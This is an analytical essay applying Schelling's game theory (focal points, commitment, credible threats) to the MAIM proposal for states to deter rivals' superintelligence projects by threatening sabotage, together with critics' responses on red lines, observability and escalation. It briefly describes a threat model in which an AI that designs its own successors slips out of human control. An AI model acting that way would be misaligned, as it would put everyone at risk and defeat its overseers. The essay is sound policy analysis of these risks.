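# Can non-state authors create credible focal points for deterrence between states?

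## What do "focal point", "commitment" and "credible" mean here?

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains by acting. In the classic account, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling treats deterrence as a way of influencing another party's choices through its expectations of how one will behave. Deterrence requires some conflict between the parties and also some common interest, if only in avoiding a disaster that would hurt both.

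A deterrence regime between states is a standing arrangement in which each government expects certain acts to bring a certain response from the others. Only governments can operate one, because only they command the forces that would respond, but people who command no forces now publish designs for such regimes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the leading example in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks could upset the balance of power, and they propose that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They call this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

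When the paper appeared, Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the company Scale AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. None of those positions carries the power to order an attack on a foreign data centre, so the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for the strategy, said that "policymakers must put this strategy into action." Whether a published text can have any effect before policymakers act depends on what deterrence requires, which some terms from game theory help explain.

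### Equilibria and focal points

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives an example with two players who can each be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 5. If both are aggressive, each gets 2. If they differ, the friendly one gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 4. A player who expects friendliness does best by being friendly (5 against 4), and a player who expects aggression does best by being aggressive (2 against 0). So mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria, though mutual aggression is much worse for both players.

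If the payoffs change so that mutual friendliness yields 3 each, and a lone aggressor gets 5 while its victim gets 0, each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, and mutual aggression is the only equilibrium. This is the prisoners' dilemma, in which, as Myerson remarks, suggestions of friendship cannot be trusted. Advice about which equilibrium to choose is useful only when there is more than one.

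Myerson then combines the two games, so that the players play the prisoners' dilemma once and then the friendlier game. Each player's strategy is to be friendly until someone is aggressive, and aggressive from then on. A player who is aggressive in the first game gains 2 (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in the second (2 instead of 5), so the expected response deters both players from aggression. This works only because both expect aggression to be met with aggression, and other expectations would support other equilibria.

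A focal point is the one outcome, among several possible equilibria, that each party expects the others to expect. Schelling explains it with two parachutists who land in unfamiliar country. Each has a map and knows that the other has the same one, but neither knows where the other landed and they cannot talk. They must meet quickly to be rescued. Any spot on the map would work if both went there, so they cannot choose one by logic alone. The map shows roads, buildings, ponds and a single bridge. Schelling tried the problem on eight people, using a very similar map, and seven went to the bridge.

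He put other puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample. Asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York without prior arrangement, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many of them lived in New Haven, which may explain the choice of station. Uniqueness mattered a good deal. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

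What stands out also depends on who is looking. Mathematicians lost on an irregularly shaped plain might meet at its centre of gravity, but other people would not.

Focal points work even when interests diverge, as they usually do between states. Suppose the parachutists dislike walking and one has landed much farther from the bridge than the other. The farther one would argue for a closer meeting place if they could communicate. Since they can't, the farther one walks to the bridge, knowing the other will be there. In Schelling's experiments with divided interests, the disadvantaged party quite often accepted the obvious outcome for this reason.

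Each parachutist must have a copy of the map, know that the other has one, know that the other knows this, and so on. Philosophers and game theorists call this common knowledge, as distinct from mutual knowledge, where everyone knows something but may not know what the others know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor will be late. Every student may know this privately, but once one of them says it aloud, they all know that they all know.

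Saying aloud what everybody already knows can change what people do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two of the diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and no one can see her own face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners wipe their faces. Everyone already knew this, because each could see at least one messy face. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen only clean faces and wiped at once. At the second ring both wipe their faces, which they could not have worked out to do without the announcement.

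Hendrycks and colleagues want something similar of governments: they write that states' readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge".

### Commitment and credible threats

If an army can retreat across a bridge, an enemy may attack in the hope that it will. If the general burns the bridge, retreat becomes impossible or ruinous, so fighting becomes the better choice, and an enemy who sees the bridge burn has reason to expect a fight. The general gains by making one of his own options worse. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

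Schelling defined commitment precisely in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A player who commits himself "selectively reduces—visibly and irreversibly—some of his own payoffs". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse to pay it. The bet works only if the seller knows about it and it can't be reversed. Schelling notes that the seller could undo it by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

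*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, uses a game to apply the same reasoning to deterrence. Two countries dispute a territory, and each can mobilise its forces or refrain. The paper uses letters for the payoffs. The numbers below are one set that fits its ordering, with Country 1's payoff first.

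| | Country 2 mobilises | Country 2 refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 mobilises** | 0, 0 (probable war) | 4, 1 |
| **Country 1 refrains** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 (probable settlement) |

Suppose Country 1 announces that it will mobilise if Country 2 does. Country 2 can foresee that once its own troops are in place, Country 1 will get 1 by staying at home and 0 by mobilising, so keeping its word would be against Country 1's interest. Country 2 therefore ignores the announcement, mobilises and gets 4.

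Now suppose Country 1 has arranged to lose 2 if it fails to respond. Staying at home is then worth −1 and mobilising is still worth 0, so Country 1 would respond. Country 2 has to choose between 0 and 3, so it refrains. Both countries end with 3, and Country 1 never incurs the penalty. If the penalty had been smaller than 1, Country 1 would still have preferred to back down, and Country 2 would have known it. Schelling likewise argues that, for commitments in general, a penalty that is too small is just a loss that a player inflicts on itself.

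A threat is credible when the other side believes that the threatener would carry it out, because doing so would at that point be the threatener's best choice. The economist Reinhard Selten later turned this into a formal requirement that a strategy be optimal at every stage of a game, not only along the path the players expect to follow. A threat can be credible without being certain. In the game above, any chance of retaliation greater than one in four is enough to deter Country 2, since a three-in-four chance of getting 4 is worth no more than a sure 3. A threat can also be too severe to believe. Schelling's example is a long jail term for overtime parking.

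Some threats are credible with almost no effort to make them so. Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment* begins by contrasting California with France. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France, and Washington went to great lengths to persuade Moscow that they would. Schelling adds that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had sat up all night checking whether that was the right policy. Britain's declaration of war over Poland was different, because the government could have decided otherwise.

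Schelling suggests calling a statement that you will do something a "threat" if you would rather not do it when the time comes, and a "warning" if you would have reason to do it anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, while telling him that you will call the police is a warning. A warning needs no commitment, but you may still have to convince the other side that it is true.

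This distinction matters a great deal in the AI case. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, argue that capable nations would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. If governments would rather strike than let such a project finish, a published text could help just by spelling out the incentives they already have. If they would hold back because a strike might start a war, they would need a commitment that, like a burnt bridge, kept them from backing down. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, accordingly treats governments' fear of a rival's superintelligence as a forecast and examines the grounds for it.

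### What an outsider can and cannot supply

Schelling's definition concerns a player's own payoffs, so in the table the penalty of 2 has to fall on Country 1. An author outside government can recommend the penalty, or stake a personal reputation on the prediction that Country 1 will respond. But if Country 1 then stays at home, the author's embarrassment does not change Country 1's payoffs, and Country 2 knows that. Words alone are also weak evidence, since, as Schelling notes, a man can show that he has a loaded gun but cannot prove it by saying so.

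The ways around this problem still depend on the government. Schelling notes that negotiators often make public statements to stir up opinion at home, so that any concession would look like surrender. An outside writer may help to stir up that opinion, but it constrains a government most when officials have taken the position themselves. A government can also hand the decision to someone with a stronger motive to respond. Schelling mentions proposals of the late 1950s to put nuclear weapons in the hands of European governments, whose resolve an attacker might doubt less than Washington's.

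Focal points are different. The bridge on the parachutists' map has no authority over either of them and nothing to lose, and Schelling thought that a mediator could create a focal point by suggestion. So two questions need separate answers:

- Can an outsider make rival governments expect the same conduct of each other?
- Can an outsider make a threat believable?

The answer to one question could be yes while the answer to the other is no. Two governments might read the same proposal and agree exactly on the red line, the threshold whose crossing is supposed to bring a response, while each privately thinks the other would do nothing. Or a government might have bound itself so firmly to act against "dangerous" AI projects that no one doubts it would, while its rivals cannot tell which projects count.

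The questions overlap in one case, when the punishment is itself an equilibrium. In Myerson's two-stage game, the players punish a cheat by moving to the worse of two equilibria. Once both expect hostility, hostility is each one's best choice, so getting them to expect the punishment also makes it credible. Country 1's threat to mobilise is different, because Country 1 prefers to back down once Country 2's troops are in place.

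### Who counts as a non-state author

A non-state author here is someone who publishes a proposal for how states should behave but has no authority to bind any of them. The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), a set of principles from the United Nations' body of legal experts, offers a workable test of that authority. A declaration binds a state internationally only if it comes from an authority with the power to make it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power by office, and a state may authorise other representatives within their own fields. The principle concerns legal obligations, and a threat to retaliate needs no legal form, but the test still separates people who can speak for a state from people who can only advise one.

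The appearance of authority can also matter. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes archipelago. The note was void under Colombian law because he had no authority to make such a commitment, but Colombia has not challenged its validity internationally.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are non-state authors by this test. So is a former minister or general, who may still have friends in office but can no longer commit a government to anything. Institutes funded largely by governments are harder to classify. Schelling called the RAND Corporation, the American research institute where much early nuclear strategy was written, "quasi-governmental". Its analysts could not commit the US government, but a foreign reader might suspect that they knew what officials were thinking.

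Official advisory commissions are the hardest case. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has proposed a Manhattan Project to build advanced AI. The commission has no power to start such a project or to commit the United States to one. But it is a public body with a congressional mandate, so a reader in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether its proposal was advice or an early sign of policy.

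## What did Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, and what must governments do for it to work?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect every powerful state to fear that a rival will build a superintelligence. A rival that kept control of it could gain weapons and an economy that nobody else could match. Such a state, they write, "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs." If the rival lost control, the superintelligence would endanger everybody, including the rival's allies. States therefore have reason to stop a rival's project whether or not they think the rival can control the superintelligence.

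Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about a route to superintelligence they call an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. A lead of a few months is a modest advantage while people still do much of the research, but once AI systems design their own successors, it could become an enormous gap in capability, just when human oversight is weakest.

From this, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang infer that governments will spy on rivals' AI projects. If a government finds a project it cannot tolerate, it can respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattack and, as a last resort, physical attack on data centres. They call these "maiming attacks". The conflict could also escalate to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that foresees maiming attacks should give up its bid for dominance, or at least proceed slowly enough not to alarm anyone.

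In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja say they hope deterrence will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a regime based on verification. The original strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive in AI, but deterrence is the part that depends on what rival governments expect of each other.

### Stopping a project or punishing it

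The name MAIM recalls MAD, the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAD, a state that attacks can expect a devastating counterattack, while under MAIM, a state that tries to build dominant AI can expect rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. David Abecassis's critique for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Refining MAIM* (2025), uses the standard terms. Deterrence by denial makes an act likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return even if the act succeeds.

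Denial deters less well when the prize is huge. Suppose, for illustration, that sole possession of a superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, trying to build one costs 5, a successfully sabotaged project yields nothing, and not trying is worth 0. Trying is then the better choice unless rivals have more than a 95 per cent chance of stopping the project. If rivals also inflicted a further loss of 100 when they stopped it, a chance of just under 50 per cent would deter the state.

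Abecassis doubts that sabotage can come near the first figure. He expects it only to delay projects, because developers can go back to an earlier version of a model and an attack is unlikely to reach all of their widely distributed hardware. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued more slowly. He concludes that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

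Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation made the related argument in 2025 that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its project, because it loses the project either way. In the illustration above, the two outcomes differ only by the 5 already spent.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The threat forces such a state to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It may also steer the state away from the riskiest methods, and if the state persists anyway, its rivals learn something about its intentions. These effects slow a rival and help others watch it, which is less than the original claim that no power would dare to make the attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja also keep that stronger claim, since they don't believe that a state expecting the full series of responses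 would press on regardless.

### The work that a text leaves to governments

Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM arises from the situation states are in, but they list steps governments should take to keep it stable. States should make the escalation ladder clear, so that a small act of sabotage is not mistaken for the start of a war. They should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They should learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, using inspections to help. And they should reach understandings against hardening AI projects so thoroughly that no rival could stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these understandings to the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence.

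A published text can do part of this work, as the following table sets out.

| Element of the regime | What a text can supply | What only governments can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | An argument that a rival's AI monopoly, or its loss of control, threatens survival | Intelligence about real projects, and leaders who act on it |
| Escalation ladder | An ordered list of responses | The means for each response, and signals of readiness to use them |
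| Red line | A candidate, such as intelligence recursion | A statement that crossing it will bring a response |
| Remote data centres | Reasons for building them away from cities | Planning decisions, or pressure on the companies that build them |
| Inspection | Designs for verification | Consent to admit inspectors, and trust in their findings |
| Limits on hardening | An argument that mutual vulnerability keeps the peace | Restraint in protecting one's own projects |

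The requirement in the last row is the most demanding, because governments must leave some of their most valuable assets open to attack. Delaney says that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should advise against the highest level of cybersecurity at AI companies, so that rivals can monitor the companies and use cyberattacks before they consider missiles.

In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja pointed out that security at most AI companies was "remarkably lax" and that data centres were too large and hot to hide easily. MAIM needs this vulnerability, but it existed because companies had not spent the money to remove it. No government had chosen it as policy, so a rival could not read it as a sign that Washington accepted the regime. It would also disappear if companies improved their security for commercial reasons.

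### Description, forecast or proposal?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM is already the default, and that for it to work, states need only "collectively recognize their strategic situation". But they also say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, and they discuss at length how to maintain the regime. If the regime already exists, it is odd that governments must be told about it and asked to maintain it.

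In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that they could not tell whether Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were describing how the world will work or saying how it should work. A reader who defended the strategy in the comments conceded that this "could have been clearer". This reader took the descriptive claim to be that states can cripple each other's large AI projects and have motives to do so, and the normative claim to be that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes and projects become easier to hide or protect.

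That makes the two halves consistent, but "states could sabotage each other and might want to" describes capabilities and motives, not yet deterrence. Deterrence exists only when each government expects the other to act and changes its own plans as a result. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to granting this when they write of converting "the default regime of unstructured preemption" into something more stable. On that wording, the default is a danger of ill-judged attacks, and MAIM is the remedy that governments would have to build.

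Each way of reading the strategy gives its authors a different job.

If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are describing a situation that already exists, their announcement would help only those governments that had already worked out the danger and were unsure whether their rivals had. A government still could not see whether another was willing to attack a data centre, and three private citizens cannot reveal that.

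If the proposal is a forecast, Delaney has estimated how likely it is to be right. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. Delaney treats whether such a regime would survive for years as a separate question, and thinks that would depend on verification.

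Publishing a forecast can change what happens. A government that believed this one might hold back, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope, or it might equally try to escape the threat by burying its data centres before anyone could attack them. Wildeford and Delaney describe the second course for the United States, which would promise massive retaliation for any maiming attack, harden its AI projects, and make it hard for a rival to judge their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

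If it is a proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are advisers, and it has no effect until a government takes their advice. This reading best fits the measures for maintaining deterrence, because none of them will happen unless governments act.

The authors deny that they are encouraging attacks, saying that those who analysed mutual assured destruction (MAD) were not advocating nuclear war. This is a fair defence of their escalation ladder, since saying that a state might bomb a data centre is not the same as recommending it. It is a weaker defence of the rest of the paper. A strategist could explain how MAD worked without asking anyone to build a missile, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say outright that MAIM "advocates for escalation ladders of sabotage". They want states to be ready to attack so that they will not have to, which can reasonably be called advocating a deterrent, though not war.

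Mazarr raises another difficulty with the comparison to MAD in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. On his account, nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other could always strike back, whereas MAIM relies on each side being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ, but say that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of a retaliatory system. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to an attack, and the United States and China both do.

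### Do governments have to believe in it already?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise the objection that bears most directly on focal points in *Against racing to AGI*. They think deterrence could buy time, but argue that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work." A state will slow down only if it expects sabotage or escalation, and it will expect these mostly if it thinks its rival regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a path to domination.

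They add a warning from the Cuban missile crisis that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. A regime based on shared expectations can fail if even one commander, minister or company executive does not share them.

Wildeford and Delaney raise the same doubt. They list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work, and the last is that both sides understood it. They write that nations do not yet operate on MAIM principles and that "this paper may not succeed in changing that." They also suspect that governments will not see how much is at stake until late, or will lack the confidence to risk a war over it.

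Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little prompting to spy on a rival's AI projects or prepare cyberattacks on them, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. They add that many analysts in the American national security establishment know the argument for MAIM, and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are just as alert.

The point about agencies is strong, but it concerns capability. An agency can prepare an attack for general purposes without its government having any view on which AI projects are intolerable. The point about analysts is weaker, because leaders may not understand the argument even if analysts in both countries do. A focal point also requires each side to believe that the other has understood the argument. Beijing cannot infer what Washington expects it to do from an assumption about Chinese analysts, even a sensible one.

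What evidence the critics offer on actual perceptions suggests otherwise. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither side seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. In his account, American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports on Chinese officials' views agreed that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. He still expects China's awareness to grow as the technology advances, which is one reason for his 70 per cent figure.

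So the objection is right about what the regime needs, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could still have a role. If officials lack a belief because they have not yet thought about the problem, a text can prompt them to think about it. If they have thought about it and disagree, a text has to persuade officials in both capitals.

### The dispute over red lines

Two governments could share the general fear without knowing which acts would bring a response. Hendrycks and colleagues offer intelligence recursion as the main candidate for a red line, and an appendix lists three critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Soon after publication, Hendrycks gave thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a more concrete example in a post on the social network X. He thought a recursion would probably take months and that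 rivals could detect it.

The phrase "fully automated AI research" is distinctive enough to serve as a focal point, but it is hard to tell when a state has reached that stage. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Abecassis expects AI to speed up AI researchers' work smoothly over time, with no obvious day on which assistance becomes automation.

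Abecassis sets three conditions for a red line. A state must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing it, others must be able to monitor it, and the deterring state must be able to communicate it clearly. He thinks recursion comes too late to be safe, since acceptable uses of AI in programming are only a short step from dangerous ones. Moving the line back to the capabilities that make recursion possible brings other problems:

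- A new model that is better at programming in general will probably also be better at AI research, so a line drawn around AI research would catch a great deal of ordinary progress.
- Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.
- A model can gain abilities after its main training, through further training or through software that lets it act as an agent, in ways that its developers did not foresee.

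If a model's developers do not know whether it will cross the line, a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to know either.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable red line, because most projections give it months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. Their more important reply is that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also constrain behaviour despite using deliberately vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that vagueness has limits, since a threat to attack anyone who reaches "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would not shape anyone's expectations.

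A threat can clearly deter even when retaliation is uncertain, as in the mobilisation game. But in that game both countries could see whether troops had mobilised. Abecassis's example of American policy on Taiwan is similar. The United States leaves open whether it would fight, but nobody doubts what a large-scale invasion would look like. Under MAIM, it is unclear which act would trigger a response, and a state that does not know whether it has committed that act may not know that it has anything to fear.

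The power grid also fits this pattern. A blackout across the United States would be obvious, even if no one can say in advance how large a blackout would have to be to start a war. It is also hard to tell whether the vague threat has prevented an attack, since a rival could have other reasons for leaving the grid alone.

Besides, Wildeford and Delaney cite the same kind of American threat, from the 2018 nuclear posture review, as a reason for China to hesitate before attacking an American AI project. If a vague nuclear threat keeps rivals from attacking the power grid, it may keep them from attacking data centres too. The ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja rely on would then protect the AI project as much as it threatened it.

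The comparison with law leaves out the courts. When two people disagree about what was reasonable, a judge decides, and over the years such rulings give the word a fairly settled meaning. Rival states have no judge. Hendrycks and Khoja propose continuing talks between governments instead, which could serve much of the same purpose, but only governments can hold them.

Delaney listed unclear red lines as a fault in April 2025, but by December he took the case for ambiguity more seriously. He notes that nobody can say exactly what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that incursions would go unpunished. A vague line like this leads Russia to avoid the worst provocations but keep testing milder ones. Those may be tolerable with aircraft, but critics expect a state to reach superintelligence through a long series of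 mild steps.

States might also draw the line by acting. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if all other communication fails, early escalations can serve as a message that a line has been crossed. Delaney likewise thinks that China would begin with small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. This is probably the most promising way for a threshold to emerge without a prior agreement, but it is in tension with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack. Sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it, but if the project's owners think the failure was an accident, or blame the wrong country, they learn nothing about where their rival draws the line.

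Abecassis would prefer earlier red lines that are easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A large data centre is a better focal point than a degree of automation. But under these red lines states would have to forgo advanced AI and all its benefits, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop only the dangerous projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect large data centres to become less useful as a focal point, because better algorithms and distributed computing will in time allow frontier work without them.

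### Can rivals see the line being crossed?

An agreed threshold is of little use if the two governments cannot tell when one of them has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary published by AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can count chips and data centres, but that progress may come from better algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American companies spent on comparable systems, senior American policymakers said they were surprised.

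Progress may also be too fast or too widely spread for intelligence services to follow. Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, each decentralised to some degree. Spying could itself provoke a crisis, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can also steal the rival's work.

A government with poor intelligence about a rival's AI work can make two mistakes. It might watch China stockpile chips for a national cloud-computing service, wrongly conclude that China is racing ahead, and attack. Or it might miss a new model architecture and do nothing. Arnold fears that the second mistake would seem so much worse than the first that governments would lean towards attacking early. Each would know the other was leaning the same way, which would give both another reason to hurry. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues had warned of a similar danger, a "hair-trigger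 balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but deny that MAIM causes it. They argue that states racing towards superintelligence would have poor information about each other and be tempted to strike early whether or not anyone had written about MAIM, and that the proposal at least includes measures to improve that information. This argument has some force against the charge that MAIM makes the world more dangerous, but it does not help states converge. The parachutists could coordinate because each had a copy of the same map. Two governments have no such shared map if one looks at a building and sees a chatbot service while the other sees a bid for world domination, whether or not MAIM is to blame.

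Inspections would let states check whether a rival has crossed a line. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of maiming to provide "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals". Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would have to threaten a response to the crossing of a line it cannot yet monitor to get the access it needs to monitor it. He sees a way out only if states threaten something else, such as assets unconnected with dangerous AI, which would look very much like blackmail.

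There may be a way out of this circle. As long as AI companies guard their secrets badly, spies can supply enough information to make a first threat plausible, and inspections could follow from that. The reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay made a similar point, that poor visibility was not yet a serious problem but states would eventually have to deal with it. Governments would therefore have to set up inspections while espionage still worked, and so before most of them felt any urgency.

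### Will norms adapt?

Governments now regard training an AI model as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney observe that for MAIM to work, governments would have to take nearly the opposite view, and treat large training runs as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

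The example shows that ideas about acceptable conduct can change completely within a few decades, but it is weaker evidence that they will change in time. Nobody had a nuclear weapon in 1930, and MAD came to seem sensible only after two states had built large arsenals and lived with them. The corresponding experience for AI might be a recursion already under way, which is what the regime is supposed to prevent.

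Delaney points out that norms differ between steps of the escalation ladder. States already treat cyberattacks on each other as routine, but physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted conduct. Governments could therefore come to expect covert interference with AI projects without changing their views much, and to some degree they may expect it already. They are much further from agreeing that a recursion justifies bombing. Covert interference alone may not be enough, since it slowed projects without stopping them in Abecassis's tabletop exercises.

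### Competing proposals

The critics now offer doctrines of their own. Mazarr calls his "Resilient Equilibrium". He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment will let one state dominate the rest, and rivals will have no sudden breakthrough to pre-empt. Under his doctrine, the United States and China could formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hides, disperses and hardens its own. He concedes that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

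Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War nuclear rivalry and put resilience first. They want to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American technological progress. Mueller was one of Mazarr's co-authors on the original RAND critique.

The dispute has not ended. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* referred readers to Abecassis and to Hendrycks and colleagues for "different views".

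Competing proposals make it harder to create a focal point. The house on Schelling's map worked as a meeting place because there was only one, whereas there were many crossroads. MAIM was the most widely discussed proposal of its kind, as Mazarr himself says, but governments can now choose among several, and some recommend opposite conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardens its AI projects and dismisses demands for transparency gives "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. Mazarr recommends hardening as a way to keep the peace. If China began to move its data centres underground, an American official who had read both would not know whether to feel threatened or reassured.

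## Can someone who commands no forces create a focal point in theory?

In theory, an outsider can create a focal point. Schelling's book briefly discusses mediators, who help parties reach agreement but cannot impose one. He thought that mediators could control the flow of messages and, when nothing in a situation draws both parties to the same outcome, could also create a focal point by making a "dramatic suggestion".

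Schelling gives the example of a bystander who walks into a jammed intersection and begins directing cars. He has no authority, and he makes some drivers wait while he waves others through. They follow his directions anyway, because the jam clears so much faster that even those who wait longest benefit. The caller at a square dance has a similar power. The dancers may all dislike the dances he calls, but as long as he has the microphone they can't dance anything else. Schelling also counts the white line down the middle of a road as a mediator, and thinks it could lie well off centre before drivers on the narrower side gained anything by ignoring it.

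Schelling also put a mediator into one of his puzzles. One player loses $16 and another finds it. Each must write down a claim, and if the claims add up to more than $16, both get nothing. Before they write, a respected mediator suggests to each that the owner take $11 and the finder $5, says he is suggesting the same to the other, and leaves without waiting for a reply. All fifteen people who were given the puzzle by Schelling followed the suggestion. People dividing money this way usually choose equal shares, but here one player had owned the money, so an equal split was less obvious and the mediator's figures were the only other clear signal.

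The mediator could not punish anyone who ignored him. Schelling's commitments differ because they must change the payoffs of the party making the threat.

### Two states and two lines

Suppose two states, A and B, want a common threshold at which each would sabotage the other's AI projects. There are two possible thresholds: line 1 might be the start of fully automated AI research, and line 2 a training run above a certain size. A prefers line 1 and B prefers line 2, but both would rather agree on either line than have one state continue a project it thinks is permitted while the other prepares to attack it. The table gives A's payoff first.

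| | B adopts line 1 | B adopts line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts line 1** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts line 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will adopt line 1 with probability *p*, then line 1 is worth 3*p* to A and line 2 is worth 2(1 − *p*), so line 1 is better when *p* is above 0.4. If B thinks A will adopt line 1 with probability *q*, then line 1 is worth 2*q* to B and line 2 is worth 3(1 − *q*), so B chooses line 1 only when *q* is above 0.6.

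If each government thinks the other is equally likely to adopt either line, A adopts line 1 because 0.5 is above 0.4, and B adopts line 2 because 0.5 is below 0.6. Both get nothing, even though each made a sensible choice given its beliefs.

A well-known paper that recommends line 1 could prevent this. A would choose line 1 anyway, so the paper only has to raise B's estimate of the probability that A will choose line 1 from 0.5 to above 0.6. This requires B to think that the paper has made A more likely to choose line 1, but not to find its argument convincing or come to prefer that line. If the paper recommended line 2 instead, it would have to lower A's estimate of the probability that B will choose line 1 from 0.5 to below 0.4.

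B gains from the first paper even though the paper favours A. In the game's third equilibrium, each state chooses at random, picking its own preferred line 60 per cent of the time. They match only 48 per cent of the time, and each can expect 1.2, whereas B gets 2 if both adopt line 1. B is in the same position as the drivers whom the bystander holds back.

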